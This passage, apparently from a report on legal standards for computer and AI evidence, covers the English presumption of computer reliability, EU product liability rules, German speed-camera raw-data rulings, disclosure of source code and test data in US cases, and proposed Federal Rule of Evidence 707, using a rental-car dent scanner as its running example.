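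The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It mainly asked whether the rule was fit for purpose in modern prosecutions, how easily a defendant could rebut it, and what should replace it. It also asked about experience abroad, the experts a new system would need, and how to define computer evidence.

The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates. It gave as examples accounting programs such as Horizon and automated fraud or plagiarism detectors. The reform would leave out evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, digital photographs and, less obviously, breathalyser readouts. In the hatchback case, it would cover the finding "new damage", at least if a prosecutor tried to use it, but not the photographs from Friday and Monday. The review did not cover civil claims.

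Mason objects that the items the ministry excluded also depend on software. A mobile phone extraction report, for instance, is only as accurate as the program that extracted the data. He would require the party offering electronic evidence to prove that it is genuine, in two stages. The parties would first agree on which evidence is undisputed, such as their emails to each other. The court would then order technical disclosure and expert evaluation for the rest.

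Lawal and colleagues propose three tiers of scrutiny, with closer scrutiny for systems that are more complex and less regulated. Complex probabilistic systems, including machine learning, would get the most, followed by semi-automated technologies and then regulated, rule-based devices. They want the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt that software-generated evidence is reliable, with pretrial hearings on reliability and disclosure of error reports, update records and any remote access. A dent scanner would belong in the top tier, but Horizon, a conventional accounting program, might not have. That is awkward because Horizon is the scheme's main cautionary example, though the disclosure proposals would still have covered the error log.

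BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, had called for a review of the presumption before the ministry opened its own. The Law Society of England and Wales told the ministry that nobody should assume computers are working correctly, and that regular review and disclosure of technical standards should show that they are. It wanted a further layer of certification for AI. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, in a piece on the Bar Council's website, argues for inverting the presumption and expects insurers to help bridge the gap between the reliability courts want and what manufacturers provide.

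Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records two attempts by Baroness Chakrabarti to change the law through the bill. In February 2026 she proposed bringing section 69 back, but withdrew the amendment after the minister asked for time. In March she proposed a narrower amendment that would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court was reasonably satisfied was reliable. She withdrew that too, because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

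The resulting draft is modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved amendments meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, and sent them to ministers for discussion with the peers. Section 129, one of the two, applies when a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. It expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Better compliance might therefore expose a clerk's data-entry error, but would not expose a software bug. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not change the hearsay rules, where the draft would go. In September the ministry was still promising a summary of the responses to its call for evidence,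 and the presumption remains the law.

### The case for keeping a presumption

Baroness Levitt, the minister responsible, accepted that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but she objected to the breadth of section 69. Criminal courts deal with text messages, medical records and printouts from the police national computer every day, and she feared that requiring proof that each system worked could bring the courts to a standstill. She thought the case for reform was stronger where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. The rule committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof every time.

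The argument is most persuasive for breathalysers and speed cameras. They produce evidence in very large numbers of similar cases, and letting motorists demand an engineer for every reading would delay many trials but rarely change the verdict. These readings also have support beyond the presumption. The government has to approve each type of device, and an evidential breath-test machine checks itself against a known standard when it tests a driver, so much of the checking that the presumption excuses has already been done. Nobody had done comparable checks on Horizon, and the same is true of many image models. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *15 March 2024 minutes* (2024) draw a similar distinction between comparatively simple devices and large computer systems.

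Baroness Kidron replied to the argument from volume that if computer evidence is everywhere, it matters all the more that it can be challenged. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister about other countries. In France, a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, in Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. He offered no figures on delay, and proof that nobody has altered a file does not show that the software's calculations were correct. Mason's two stages and Chakrabarti's second amendment better answer the fear of delay, because they would limit the expense to evidence that somebody has a reason to dispute.

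The government has also pointed out, according to the news site DIGIT, that the Post Office cases came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. *Bates* largely supports this. But a presumption gives an organisation less reason to look for faults, since it can win without looking. Reform would also have to cover the civil courts to help people with disputed bills. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot asked the minister to take up the civil rules as well, and an earlier amendment by Kidron would have ended the presumption in both civil and criminal cases.

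### The European Union's approach

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses the same imbalance by linking the burden of proof to disclosure. It lets people claim compensation from manufacturers, and sometimes from importers or other suppliers, for harm caused by a defective product. It covers products, including software such as AI, that are placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

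The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets without refusing disclosure altogether. It can also require a party to present evidence, such as long log files, in an easily understandable form if the cost is proportionate. A defendant can also obtain disclosure from the claimant if it shows that it needs the evidence to answer the claim.

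Article 10 then tells courts when to presume part of the claimant's case.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
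| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last is aimed at products such as machine-learning systems, and the Directive's introductory text says that claimants need not explain the inner workings of an AI system to benefit from it. How much this presumption helps claimants will vary by country, because the Directive leaves the standard of proof to national law. Where a civil court asks only whether a fact is more likely than not, someone who has shown that a defect is "likely" may have proved it already. In countries such as Germany, where the judge must ordinarily be convinced that a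 fact is true, the presumption could make a large difference.

It is not clear that any of this helps someone who receives a wrongful bill. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its introductory text, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If the scanner's barrier fell on the renter's suitcase, the renter could use Articles 9 and 10 against the scanner's maker, but an unjustified charge of $480 is pure economic loss. Someone made ill by a false accusation might try to claim for psychological harm, but would still have to establish that the software was defective, which under the Directive means less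 safe than people are entitled to expect. It is unclear how a false accusation fits that test.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 as a companion to the product rules, might have helped more claimants. It would have covered claims that someone's fault in connection with an AI system had caused harm, including kinds of loss that national law recognises but the product rules leave out. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Even under this proposal, the renter might not have obtained Friday's images, because an ordinary dent scanner would probably not have counted as high-risk.

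### The hatchback under both designs

Suppose the renter has a dim phone photo of the left rear door from Friday and knows that an employee walked round the car on Monday and noted no damage. The company refuses to refund the $480 and relies on the scanner's report.

Under a presumption like the English one, the court starts by assuming that the scanner worked. The photograph may suggest that the dent was old, and the employee's note may suggest that there was no dent, but neither identifies a fault in the scanner. A strict judge could therefore let the presumption stand, while a more careful one would apply it only to the working of the machine and weigh the note against the report. On the earlier figures, the note lowers the probability of new damage to 28%. Either way, the company has little reason to volunteer Friday's full-size images unless they help its case.

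Suppose a legislature extended the principle of Articles 9 and 10 to disputed bills. The photograph and the note would probably make the renter's objection plausible, so the court could order the company to produce both sets of images, the score, the threshold and the discarded boxes. The company would lose if Friday's images showed the dent, but the renter would have a much weaker case if they showed a smooth door. If the company refused to produce them, the court would presume the finding was wrong, and the company would need other proof, such as evidence from the mechanic who repaired the door.

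This design also has drawbacks. A renter with no photograph and no note might fail the plausibility test, though that renter may need disclosure most. A court would also have to keep its orders proportionate to a $480 bill, which probably means ordering disclosure of a folder of pictures and a few settings, but not the source code. The special help for claimants who face excessive difficulty would matter less here than in an injury case, because the company is asking for the money and has to prove its claim anyway.

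An English small-claims judge could reach much the same result without new legislation. The judge can already order further information, and could find the damage unproved if the company does not produce Friday's images.

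## Access to raw inputs, source code and test data

A renter who takes the hatchback dispute to court can ask the judge to make the company produce more than its report. The most useful request depends on the mistake the renter suspects. Possible requests range from the finding alone, which the company has already sent, to the source code, which is the instructions programmers wrote for the scanner.

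### A ladder of access

| What the accused party gets | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The finding alone | Clerical mistakes, such as the wrong car, date or door | Any mistake the machine made |
| The raw input | A reflection that the model took for a dent, or an old dent visible in Friday's images | How often the system makes such mistakes |
| The score and settings | A borderline score, a lowered threshold or an outdated software version | Whether a high score reliably means a dent |
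| The right to run the system on new cases | A weakness that shows up repeatedly, such as false flags on shiny paint | A brief fault on the day, or an error too rare to appear in the trial |
| The validation data | An advertised error rate that rests on easy cases or bad counting | Errors in conditions that nobody tested |
| The source code | Faulty arithmetic, or an undisclosed rule for discarding data | Dirty lenses, poor calibration and most of what a model learned from examples |

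Without the raw input, an expert may be able to confirm only that a finding is plausible. In a speeding case that reached Brandenburg's constitutional court, a court-appointed expert found a reading of 157 km/h plausible but could not check whether it was correct, because the device's manufacturer did not supply the raw measurements.

Testing the system on new cases can reveal a weakness without explaining it. Suppose the renter's expert photographs 100 undamaged grey doors in low sun, and the scanner's software flags five of them. If the advertised false positive rate of 1% held for such doors, the software would flag five or more in only about one trial in 300. The expert could also edit the lamp's reflection out of a disputed picture and see whether the score falls. For both tests, the expert needs the software version and threshold that the company used on Monday.

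Validation data can show that an advertised error rate means very little. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave an example in written testimony to the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which published it in *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026). ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that alerts police to gunfire, advertises 97% accuracy. According to the ACLU, the company counts every alert as correct unless a police customer reports an error, so the 97% isn't a measured accuracy rate. Chicago's inspector general reported that police found no sign of a gun-related incident after about 91% of alerts there. Some of those alerts may have been real shots that left no trace, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 91%.

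Source code is the most secret item on the ladder, but often not the most useful. A conventional program's code contains the rules that produce its results, whereas an image model's behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned from training pictures. Someone reading the scanner's code might find a mistake in how it resizes photographs, but probably wouldn't learn why it confuses reflections with dents. Even with conventional software, a list of known faults can be quicker to use than the code, as the subpostmasters found with Horizon's error log.

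The raw input is also the easiest item to lose for good, because nobody can go back and photograph the door as it was on Friday. The maker probably still has the code, and it can run another validation study next year.

### Speed cameras that kept no raw data

German courts treat a speed camera reading from an officially approved type of device as the result of a "standardised measurement procedure", which should give the same result under the same conditions. A judge can convict on such a reading without asking how the device works, unless the driver points to concrete signs of an error. The driver may have no way to find such signs if the device has discarded the measurements behind the reading.

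In June 2016, a laser device called the Traffistar S 350 recorded a driver in the Saarland town of Friedrichsthal at 27 km/h over the limit. The authorities fined the driver €100. The driver admitted being at the wheel but asked for the raw measurement data, which the device had not stored. An expert hired by the driver reported that it was impossible to check the speed independently. The local court refused to hear expert evidence on that point, and the appeal court let the conviction stand because the driver had identified no concrete error.

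The state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, overturned both decisions in *Lv 7/17* (2019). It accepted that officials had tested the device carefully and that errors were extremely rare. But the trial judge did not have to examine the measurement and the driver could not, so nobody would check the facts behind the conviction. The court compared the reading to a blood or DNA test, where nobody would let a laboratory destroy a sample straight after analysing it on the ground that its results are nearly always right. It held that a court cannot convict on the reading when the driver objects to the missing data, even if the driver gives no detailed reasons.

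The federal institute that tests such devices, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), had argued that raw data would add nothing. It had checked this model with 21,121 measurements at its own test sites. The device can also make 100 or more speed measurements of each car and reports a result only if they agree, so rechecking them would only repeat its calculations. A driver who doubted the result could ask for a new inspection of the device.

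Two other experts disagreed, one of them a professor of measurement technology. They argued that a new inspection takes place later and in different conditions, so it can't reveal a brief fault on the day of the measurement. Raw data might show that the device had rejected an unusual number of measurements, or that something had happened that the testers never considered. With records from several measurements, the experts could build their own model and look for gross errors without the maker's secret algorithm. The court found this persuasive. It expected the experts only to be able to show that a reading was implausible, not to calculate a more accurate speed than the device had.

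The PTB also told the court why the data was no longer stored. Earlier software had stored the position and time of the first and last measurement points, which drivers' experts used to estimate the speed. The PTB considered these estimates scientifically useless, so the newest version left out the times to prevent anyone from making them.

### A right to see data and a duty to create it

The Saarland ruling binds only courts in that state. In November 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided a case (2 BvR 1616/18) in which the raw data existed but the authorities had not handed them over, according to a Bundestag reply to a petition. The court approved of the standardised procedure, which spares judges from re-examining the technology in every minor traffic case. But it held that a driver can have a right to information that the authority holds outside the case file, because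 the prosecution and the defence should have comparable means of making their case.

This right covers only material that the driver specifically requests, that relates to the alleged offence and that is recognisably relevant to the defence. The court feared that without these limits, drivers would search endlessly and overload the system. A Bavarian ruling, *Anspruch auf Einsichtnahme in Rohmessdaten bei Geschwindigkeitsmessungen* (2021), accepted that the right can cover the raw data of an individual reading. In *7 OWi 952 Js 5972/22* (2022), the AG Würzburg, a local court, followed the federal decision despite many appeal-court rulings to the contrary.

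A driver then tried to extend the right to data that did not exist. A Leivtec XV3 device had recorded the driver at 22 km/h over the limit, and a local court had imposed a €105 fine. The driver said an update had stopped the device from storing measurements that earlier software had kept. The Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to take the case in *2 BvR 1167/20* (2023). It said the driver was asking for more than access, because the authority did not have the data either, and had not adequately explained why the right to a fair trial would require the state to keep or create potential evidence.

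The court therefore left open whether a better-argued complaint could establish such a duty. But it noted that appeal courts almost unanimously reject such a duty, and that experts disagree about how useful raw data are. In March 2025, the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW, 2025) also dismissed complaints about devices without raw data as inadmissible. In one of these cases, a lower court had called the Saarland requirements excessive.

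The Leivtec case also gives some support to the Saarland court's worry about unforeseen errors. The XV3 device had passed official approval, but according to the driver's lawyer, tests found measurement errors in it after the driver's appeal had failed. The lawyer added that raw data could have revealed the errors sooner.

A right to see data can by itself give organisations a reason to delete them. A company that has deleted its photographs cannot be made to hand over one that would defeat its claim. The Saarland rule removes this advantage without directly requiring storage, because authorities can rely on a reading only if the device keeps its data. However, the rule also leads courts to discard many readings that were almost certainly correct. A less drastic rule would admit the finding but give it less weight if the party relying on it could easily have kept the raw input.

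The case for keeping raw input is stronger for a dent scanner than for a speed camera, because a judge can interpret a photograph of a car door without an expert. But the German decisions are based on a citizen's rights against the state, so they would not require a private rental company to store anything.

American constitutional law is closer to the view of most German courts than to Saarland's. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that police need not preserve drivers' breath samples for retesting. It thought a preserved sample would rarely help a driver, who could challenge the result in other ways, such as by inspecting the machine.

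### What New Jersey courts have opened up

*State v. Chun* (2008) was a New Jersey case about the Alcotest 7110, which police used to test drivers' breath. A high enough reading is sufficient for a drink-driving conviction in New Jersey, so an error in the device's arithmetic could decide a case. The manufacturer, Draeger, eventually let outside software firms examine the source code.

The defendants' reviewers found an error that affected tests with a third breath sample, which police took when the first two gave results too far apart. The program could then write more data than it had reserved space for, a fault known as a buffer overflow, and report the wrong final result. A validation study of ordinary two-sample tests would have missed this. The reviewers also criticized the general quality of the programming, but the New Jersey Supreme Court did not think this made the device unreliable.

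The court allowed the readings as evidence on certain conditions. It required a correction to the software and told prosecutors to supply the device's calibration records. It also ordered the state to build a central database of test results that defendants could consult. This required the state to create records of the readings, though not of the breath itself.

Ten years later, in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court excluded Alcotest readings from devices that police had calibrated without a required thermometer check. The missing check affected more than 20,000 tests. A code review could not have found this problem, which left the readings open to doubt even if the software had no errors.

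*State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA and calculates how strongly they point to a suspect. Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use its results, and the defence asked for the source code. The maker, Cybergenetics, offered a closely supervised viewing at which the defence expert could take only handwritten notes, with liability of $1 million if the company's secrets got out. The company argued that validation studies had shown the program worked. It also said that reading the 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

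The Appellate Division, New Jersey's intermediate appeals court, ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code and related development records under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. The defence needed the material for a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough for its results to be admitted. People connected with the company had taken part in many of the validation studies, and outsiders had found mistakes in similar DNA programs. The court told trial judges to consider whether the defence has a rational basis for its request, how specific the request is, how well a protective order would safeguard the company's property, and any other circumstances particular to the case.

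In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the Appellate Division reversed a trial judge's refusal to give the defendant details of the face-recognition search that had led police to him. After an armed robbery, detectives sent a surveillance camera image to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of sets of photographs, and their selections were the prosecution's main identification evidence.

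The court held that the "identity, design, specifications, and operation" of the program, and the database it searched, were relevant to its reliability. (The ACLU's testimony credits this ruling to the state's Supreme Court, but it came from the court below.) Arteaga needed these details to argue that the search had led the police, and then the witnesses, to the wrong man. A list of other candidates might have helped him show that someone else was a plausible suspect. Under the ruling, police cannot necessarily keep a search secret by calling it a lead and relying on witnesses in court.

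In *People v. Jones* (2023), an Illinois appeals court upheld an order that let the defence seek information from the company behind ShotSpotter, after a ShotSpotter alert was the only reason police stopped the defendant. In August 2025, a federal judge in Michigan wrote in *Woodruff v. Oliver* that face-recognition searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" because of flaws in the technology and mistakes by its operators. The judge had considered studies, reports and expert testimony, which suggests that good test evidence can raise serious doubts about a system even without its source code.

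An order for disclosure can still fail if the organisation doesn't understand its own system. In a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the ACLU questioned five witnesses the police department had designated to explain its use of face recognition, and still could not learn which version of the software the department had used. A crime analyst had noticed a number under each photograph on the screen and assumed it was a confidence score, but had never known what it was called. Nobody claimed that number was a trade secret. The rental company might also be unable to explain its scanner's scores, and the renter would then need information from the scanner's supplier.

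### The trade-secret objection

Makers have understandable reasons to resist disclosure. A competitor who obtained the source code could save years of work, and a court can't undo the disclosure of a secret. Makers also argue that a program should be judged by whether its answers are right, which testing can show without revealing how it works. Publishing a fraud detection system's threshold might help thieves stay just below it, though it is hard to see how a customer could exploit a dent scanner's threshold.

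Lawyers commenting on a proposed American rule on machine evidence also raised practical objections to disclosure. William Carlucci, a lawyer, wrote in testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that the full set of training material is too large and confidential to disclose. Kaitlyn Stone, from the same law firm, told the committee that developers of language models resist disclosure partly to protect intellectual property and partly because they fear inviting lawsuits, according to the *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026). The second reason is much weaker, because evidence that a company broke the law doesn't become a trade secret just because disclosing it could harm the company.

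Stone also pointed out that the party using the output often doesn't own the software and may be unable to make the developer cooperate. That is a real difficulty for a small business that has pasted a question into a chatbot, for example. It is a weaker excuse for a rental company, which could have asked for access to test results when it negotiated its contract with the scanner's supplier, a contract in which the renter had no part.

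Some courts have accepted the makers' argument. In 2015, a California appeals court blocked an order to disclose TrueAllele's source code in the murder prosecution of Martell Chubbs, holding that the defence had not shown enough need for the code to overcome the company's trade-secret privilege. A privilege lets its holder withhold even relevant evidence, as a lawyer can withhold a client's confidences.

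The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise a special privilege for trade secrets. Defendants already have to show that material is relevant, and a judge can protect it with an order limiting its use. Companies that sue each other routinely exchange trade secrets under such orders, although they are often direct competitors. A criminal defendant is much less likely to compete with the company whose secrets are disclosed. Wexler also warns that a privilege would encourage companies to claim secrecy too often, since a defendant who can't see the material will struggle to dispute the claim.

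This argument seems convincing for criminal cases, where the defendant risks prison and the code's owner mainly risks a leak that a court can punish. In the hatchback dispute, the renter mainly needs photographs of the car. These reveal almost nothing about how the model works, so a judge can order their disclosure and may never have to decide whether the code is secret.

A typical protective order names the experts who may see the material, makes them work on a secure computer, and bars them from using what they learn for any other purpose. The parties file sensitive passages under seal. Such an order can also keep flaws in the code secret. In 2016, a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to give the defence the source code of its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, under a protective order. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program left some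 data out of its calculations in a way the laboratory had not publicly described. The order kept Adams from sharing this finding with other defendants whose cases had relied on the program. The judge lifted it in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica.

A better order would protect the code but let the expert report faults that could affect other people. The lawyer Robert Friedman warned the Advisory Committee that unless the rules require early disclosure, parties will fight over source code and protective orders in the last weeks before trial. A defendant who wins access a few days before the hearing may have no time to use the code.

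### Independent tests and research licences

A research licence lets outsiders run a program on their own test cases, usually for a fee and without seeing the source code. Roth, who studies machine testimony, recommended such licences in her 2026 testimony to the Advisory Committee. She wrote that some developers sell access only to police laboratories, while others offer licences in theory but demand a veto over publication, which lets them suppress bad results and advertise good ones.

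Roth asked that judges deciding whether a program is reliable also consider whether parties and independent researchers can actually obtain licences, and whether the owner has disclosed as much about the program as a human expert would have to disclose about an opinion. The owner would have no new duty to disclose, but the judge could count missing information against the party offering the output. She thought proper scrutiny would require source code only in some cases.

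Roth responded in the hearing to the complaint that this would burden the courts, saying that judges already handle requests for code and test data when a human expert relies on a program. The same questions should be allowed about a program when no expert is involved. Her approach also answers part of Stone's objection, because a developer that wants customers to be able to use its output in court would have a commercial reason to allow independent testing.

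The ACLU's written testimony listed what someone may need to know to judge a system: its purpose and design, its training data and algorithms, how people tested and improved it, and how the user set it up. But Lauren Yu, who spoke for the ACLU at the hearing, said that an independent audit of how a model performs could often replace a review of its training data. For example, if all the faces in a million training photographs were white, the developer could disclose that in a written answer, and nobody would need to look at the photographs.

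Independent testing is especially useful in small disputes, because one published study can help thousands of people who can't afford an expert. If testers found that the hatchback's scanner often flagged nonexistent damage on wet cars, every renter who returned a car in the rain could cite the result. But the ACLU also pointed out that a technology can work well in general and fail in a particular case because of poor calibration or a missed update. The renter could use the study to show that the scanner makes such mistakes, but would still need the photographs to show that it made one on the left rear door.

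## When courts admit machine output

A renter with the photographs and the scanner's settings can use them to argue that the scanner's finding deserves little weight. At a full trial, the renter can first argue that the judge should exclude the finding. American courts decide that question under rules written mainly for documents and human experts. Suppose the rental company sues over the hatchback in a court that applies the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied. No company would sue over $480, but it might sue over a fleet of damaged trucks, and the same tests would apply.

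### From authentication to expert testimony

The company first has to authenticate its evidence. Rule 901(a) requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the company claims. Testimony from an employee who recognises the car and the lot is usually enough to authenticate Monday's photograph. The judge doesn't have to believe the employee, as long as a reasonable jury could.

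One way to authenticate machine output, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". An employee of the company might explain that the car rolled past the cameras, that the software compared the images with Friday's, and that its flags are usually right. The rule treats accuracy as part of authenticity, even though a genuine scanner report can be wrong about the door. The company therefore has to meet only the low standard of proof for authenticity when it shows that the scanner is accurate.

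The company may not need the employee to testify. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produced a record and that the system produces accurate results. The company must give the renter notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. The renter can still object that the finding is unreliable, but the certificate replaces the witness whom the renter's lawyer would have questioned about it.

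Expert witnesses face a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must persuade the judge that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reliably applies them to the case. The judge must find each of these more likely than not. A 2023 amendment spelled out that standard because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

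Federal judges assess an expert's method using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether any standards control its use, and how widely scientists in the field accept it. No single factor is decisive. If an engineer testifies about a rental company's damage scanner, the renter's lawyer can ask how often it wrongly flags wet cars, and a judge who hears no good answer may exclude the finding.

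Some states, including New York and Washington, use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected an early lie detector based on blood pressure. Under this test, a new scientific method must be generally accepted in its field, so the judge looks mainly at what specialists think of it. For a dent scanner, it is hard to say who those specialists are, since the people who know most about it probably work for companies that sell it.

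### A finding without an expert

Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, applies when a scanner's engineer testifies that a scan shows a new dent, but it may not apply when the employee who clicked "confirm" testifies that the scanner reported one. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) illustrates this gap with a witness who merely "pressed the button" and presents a face-recognition result without knowing how the system works. The same gap exists when a party submits AI output with a Rule 902(13) certificate and no witness.

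Two other rules may offer little help. Rule 701 stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, but the employee can reply that he is giving no opinion of his own and only reporting what was on the screen. The rule against hearsay generally stops a witness from repeating what someone said out of court to prove that it was true, but it covers only statements by people, not a scanner's output. The company may therefore find it easier to get the result admitted through a witness who knows nothing about the scanner than through one who built it.

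Judges can still exclude machine output under Rule 403 if the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The Justice Department thinks they can also require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. But both rules are discretionary, and a judge has little reason to use them if no one objects.

### How courts use Rule 901(b)(9)

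In principle, the words "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) could close some of the gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, examines how often they matter. It found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss authentication under the rule. The court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them, and in the other seven it excluded the evidence or held that the trial judge should have. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two cases.

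Almost all the cases involved data from fairly complex electronics, such as phones, computers and GPS devices. In one, a witness had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail, and the Eighth Circuit considered whether her testimony showed that the tag was accurate. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. So some judges do take the wording on accuracy seriously, but 13 of the 19 opinions also mentioned authentication by a witness with knowledge, which does not require proof of accuracy.

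Nineteen opinions in more than six years is few, but that count excludes the many evidence rulings judges make orally. Law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because it treats a question of reliability as one of authenticity. The committee agreed that the rule is an odd fit but did not want to repeal it without considering simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors, though none of the 19 cases involved such a machine.

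### Video, a chatbot and gunshots

Judges have excluded AI output that a party presented through an expert. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a man on trial in Washington state for killing three people outside a bar claimed self-defence. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that their expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. A prosecution expert testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and contained detail that the phone had not recorded. The defence expert did not know what footage the software had been trained on. The judge found that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and excluded the enhanced video under the *Frye* standard. The defence could still show the jury the original.

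*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a New York dispute over how a trustee had managed a trust. A damages expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his calculations, but could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answers. On three court computers, the judge asked Copilot what $250,000 in a particular investment fund would have grown to over about 16 years. The answers ranged from $948,209.63 to a little over $951,000. They differed by only about 0.3%, but a calculation from fixed historical prices should give the same answer each time. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that courts should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it. Other courts don't have to follow this ruling.

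A state's test for expert evidence does not by itself determine whether courts admit gunshot detection evidence. In *State v. Hill* (2014), the Nebraska Supreme Court, which follows *Daubert*, upheld a decision to admit ShotSpotter evidence. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court held that a judge should not have admitted ShotSpotter evidence without first holding a hearing under the state's version of *Frye*. The court did not have to find that the system was inaccurate to reach that ruling.

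A human expert can also be held responsible for an AI mistake. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota was defending a law against political deepfakes, and its expert on misinformation had used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, which cited two articles that did not exist. A federal judge did not doubt the expert's qualifications, but she excluded the declaration because the false citations had destroyed his credibility. An employee reading from a scanner's screen has no comparable reputation to lose and could truthfully blame the machine for a mistake.

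### Proposed Rule 707

The committee began studying AI evidence in 2023 and proposed a new rule for machine output offered without an expert. On 2 May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee above it agreed to publication in June. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* quotes Furman as saying of the proposal, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved".

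The text published on 15 August 2025 required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the rule would have covered the same conclusion from a witness. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". Under that text, the company in the hatchback case could no longer avoid Rule 702 by having an employee present the output instead of an engineer.

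The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 received by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Read literally, it could cover emails, faxes and a plain copy of a phone's contents. Others could not tell what counted as a simple scientific instrument. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the draft would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers may take a rule on how to admit machine output without an expert as an invitation to do so. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply seems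 right, because the draft would have added a test where there may now be none, but more parties might still have tried to admit such evidence under the new rule.

Another objection was to borrowing Rule 702's language at all. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) argued that judges should not have to adapt language meant for human experts to models and algorithms, and that the committee should write separate standards. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, thought separate standards would cause trouble whenever an expert relied on AI, because the judge would have to apply one standard to the software and another to the expert.

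In May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts. One always required an expert to establish admissibility, and another also required the expert to testify at trial. Members preferred the remaining version, which ordinarily requires an expert but allows exceptions.

| | August 2025 version | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it | The same, but only if artificial intelligence produced it |
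| What the proponent must show | Rule 702's requirements, by cross-reference | The same requirements, written out in full |
| Expert | No requirement | Ordinarily necessary for admission; other proof may do in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice | None in the text | Reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond |
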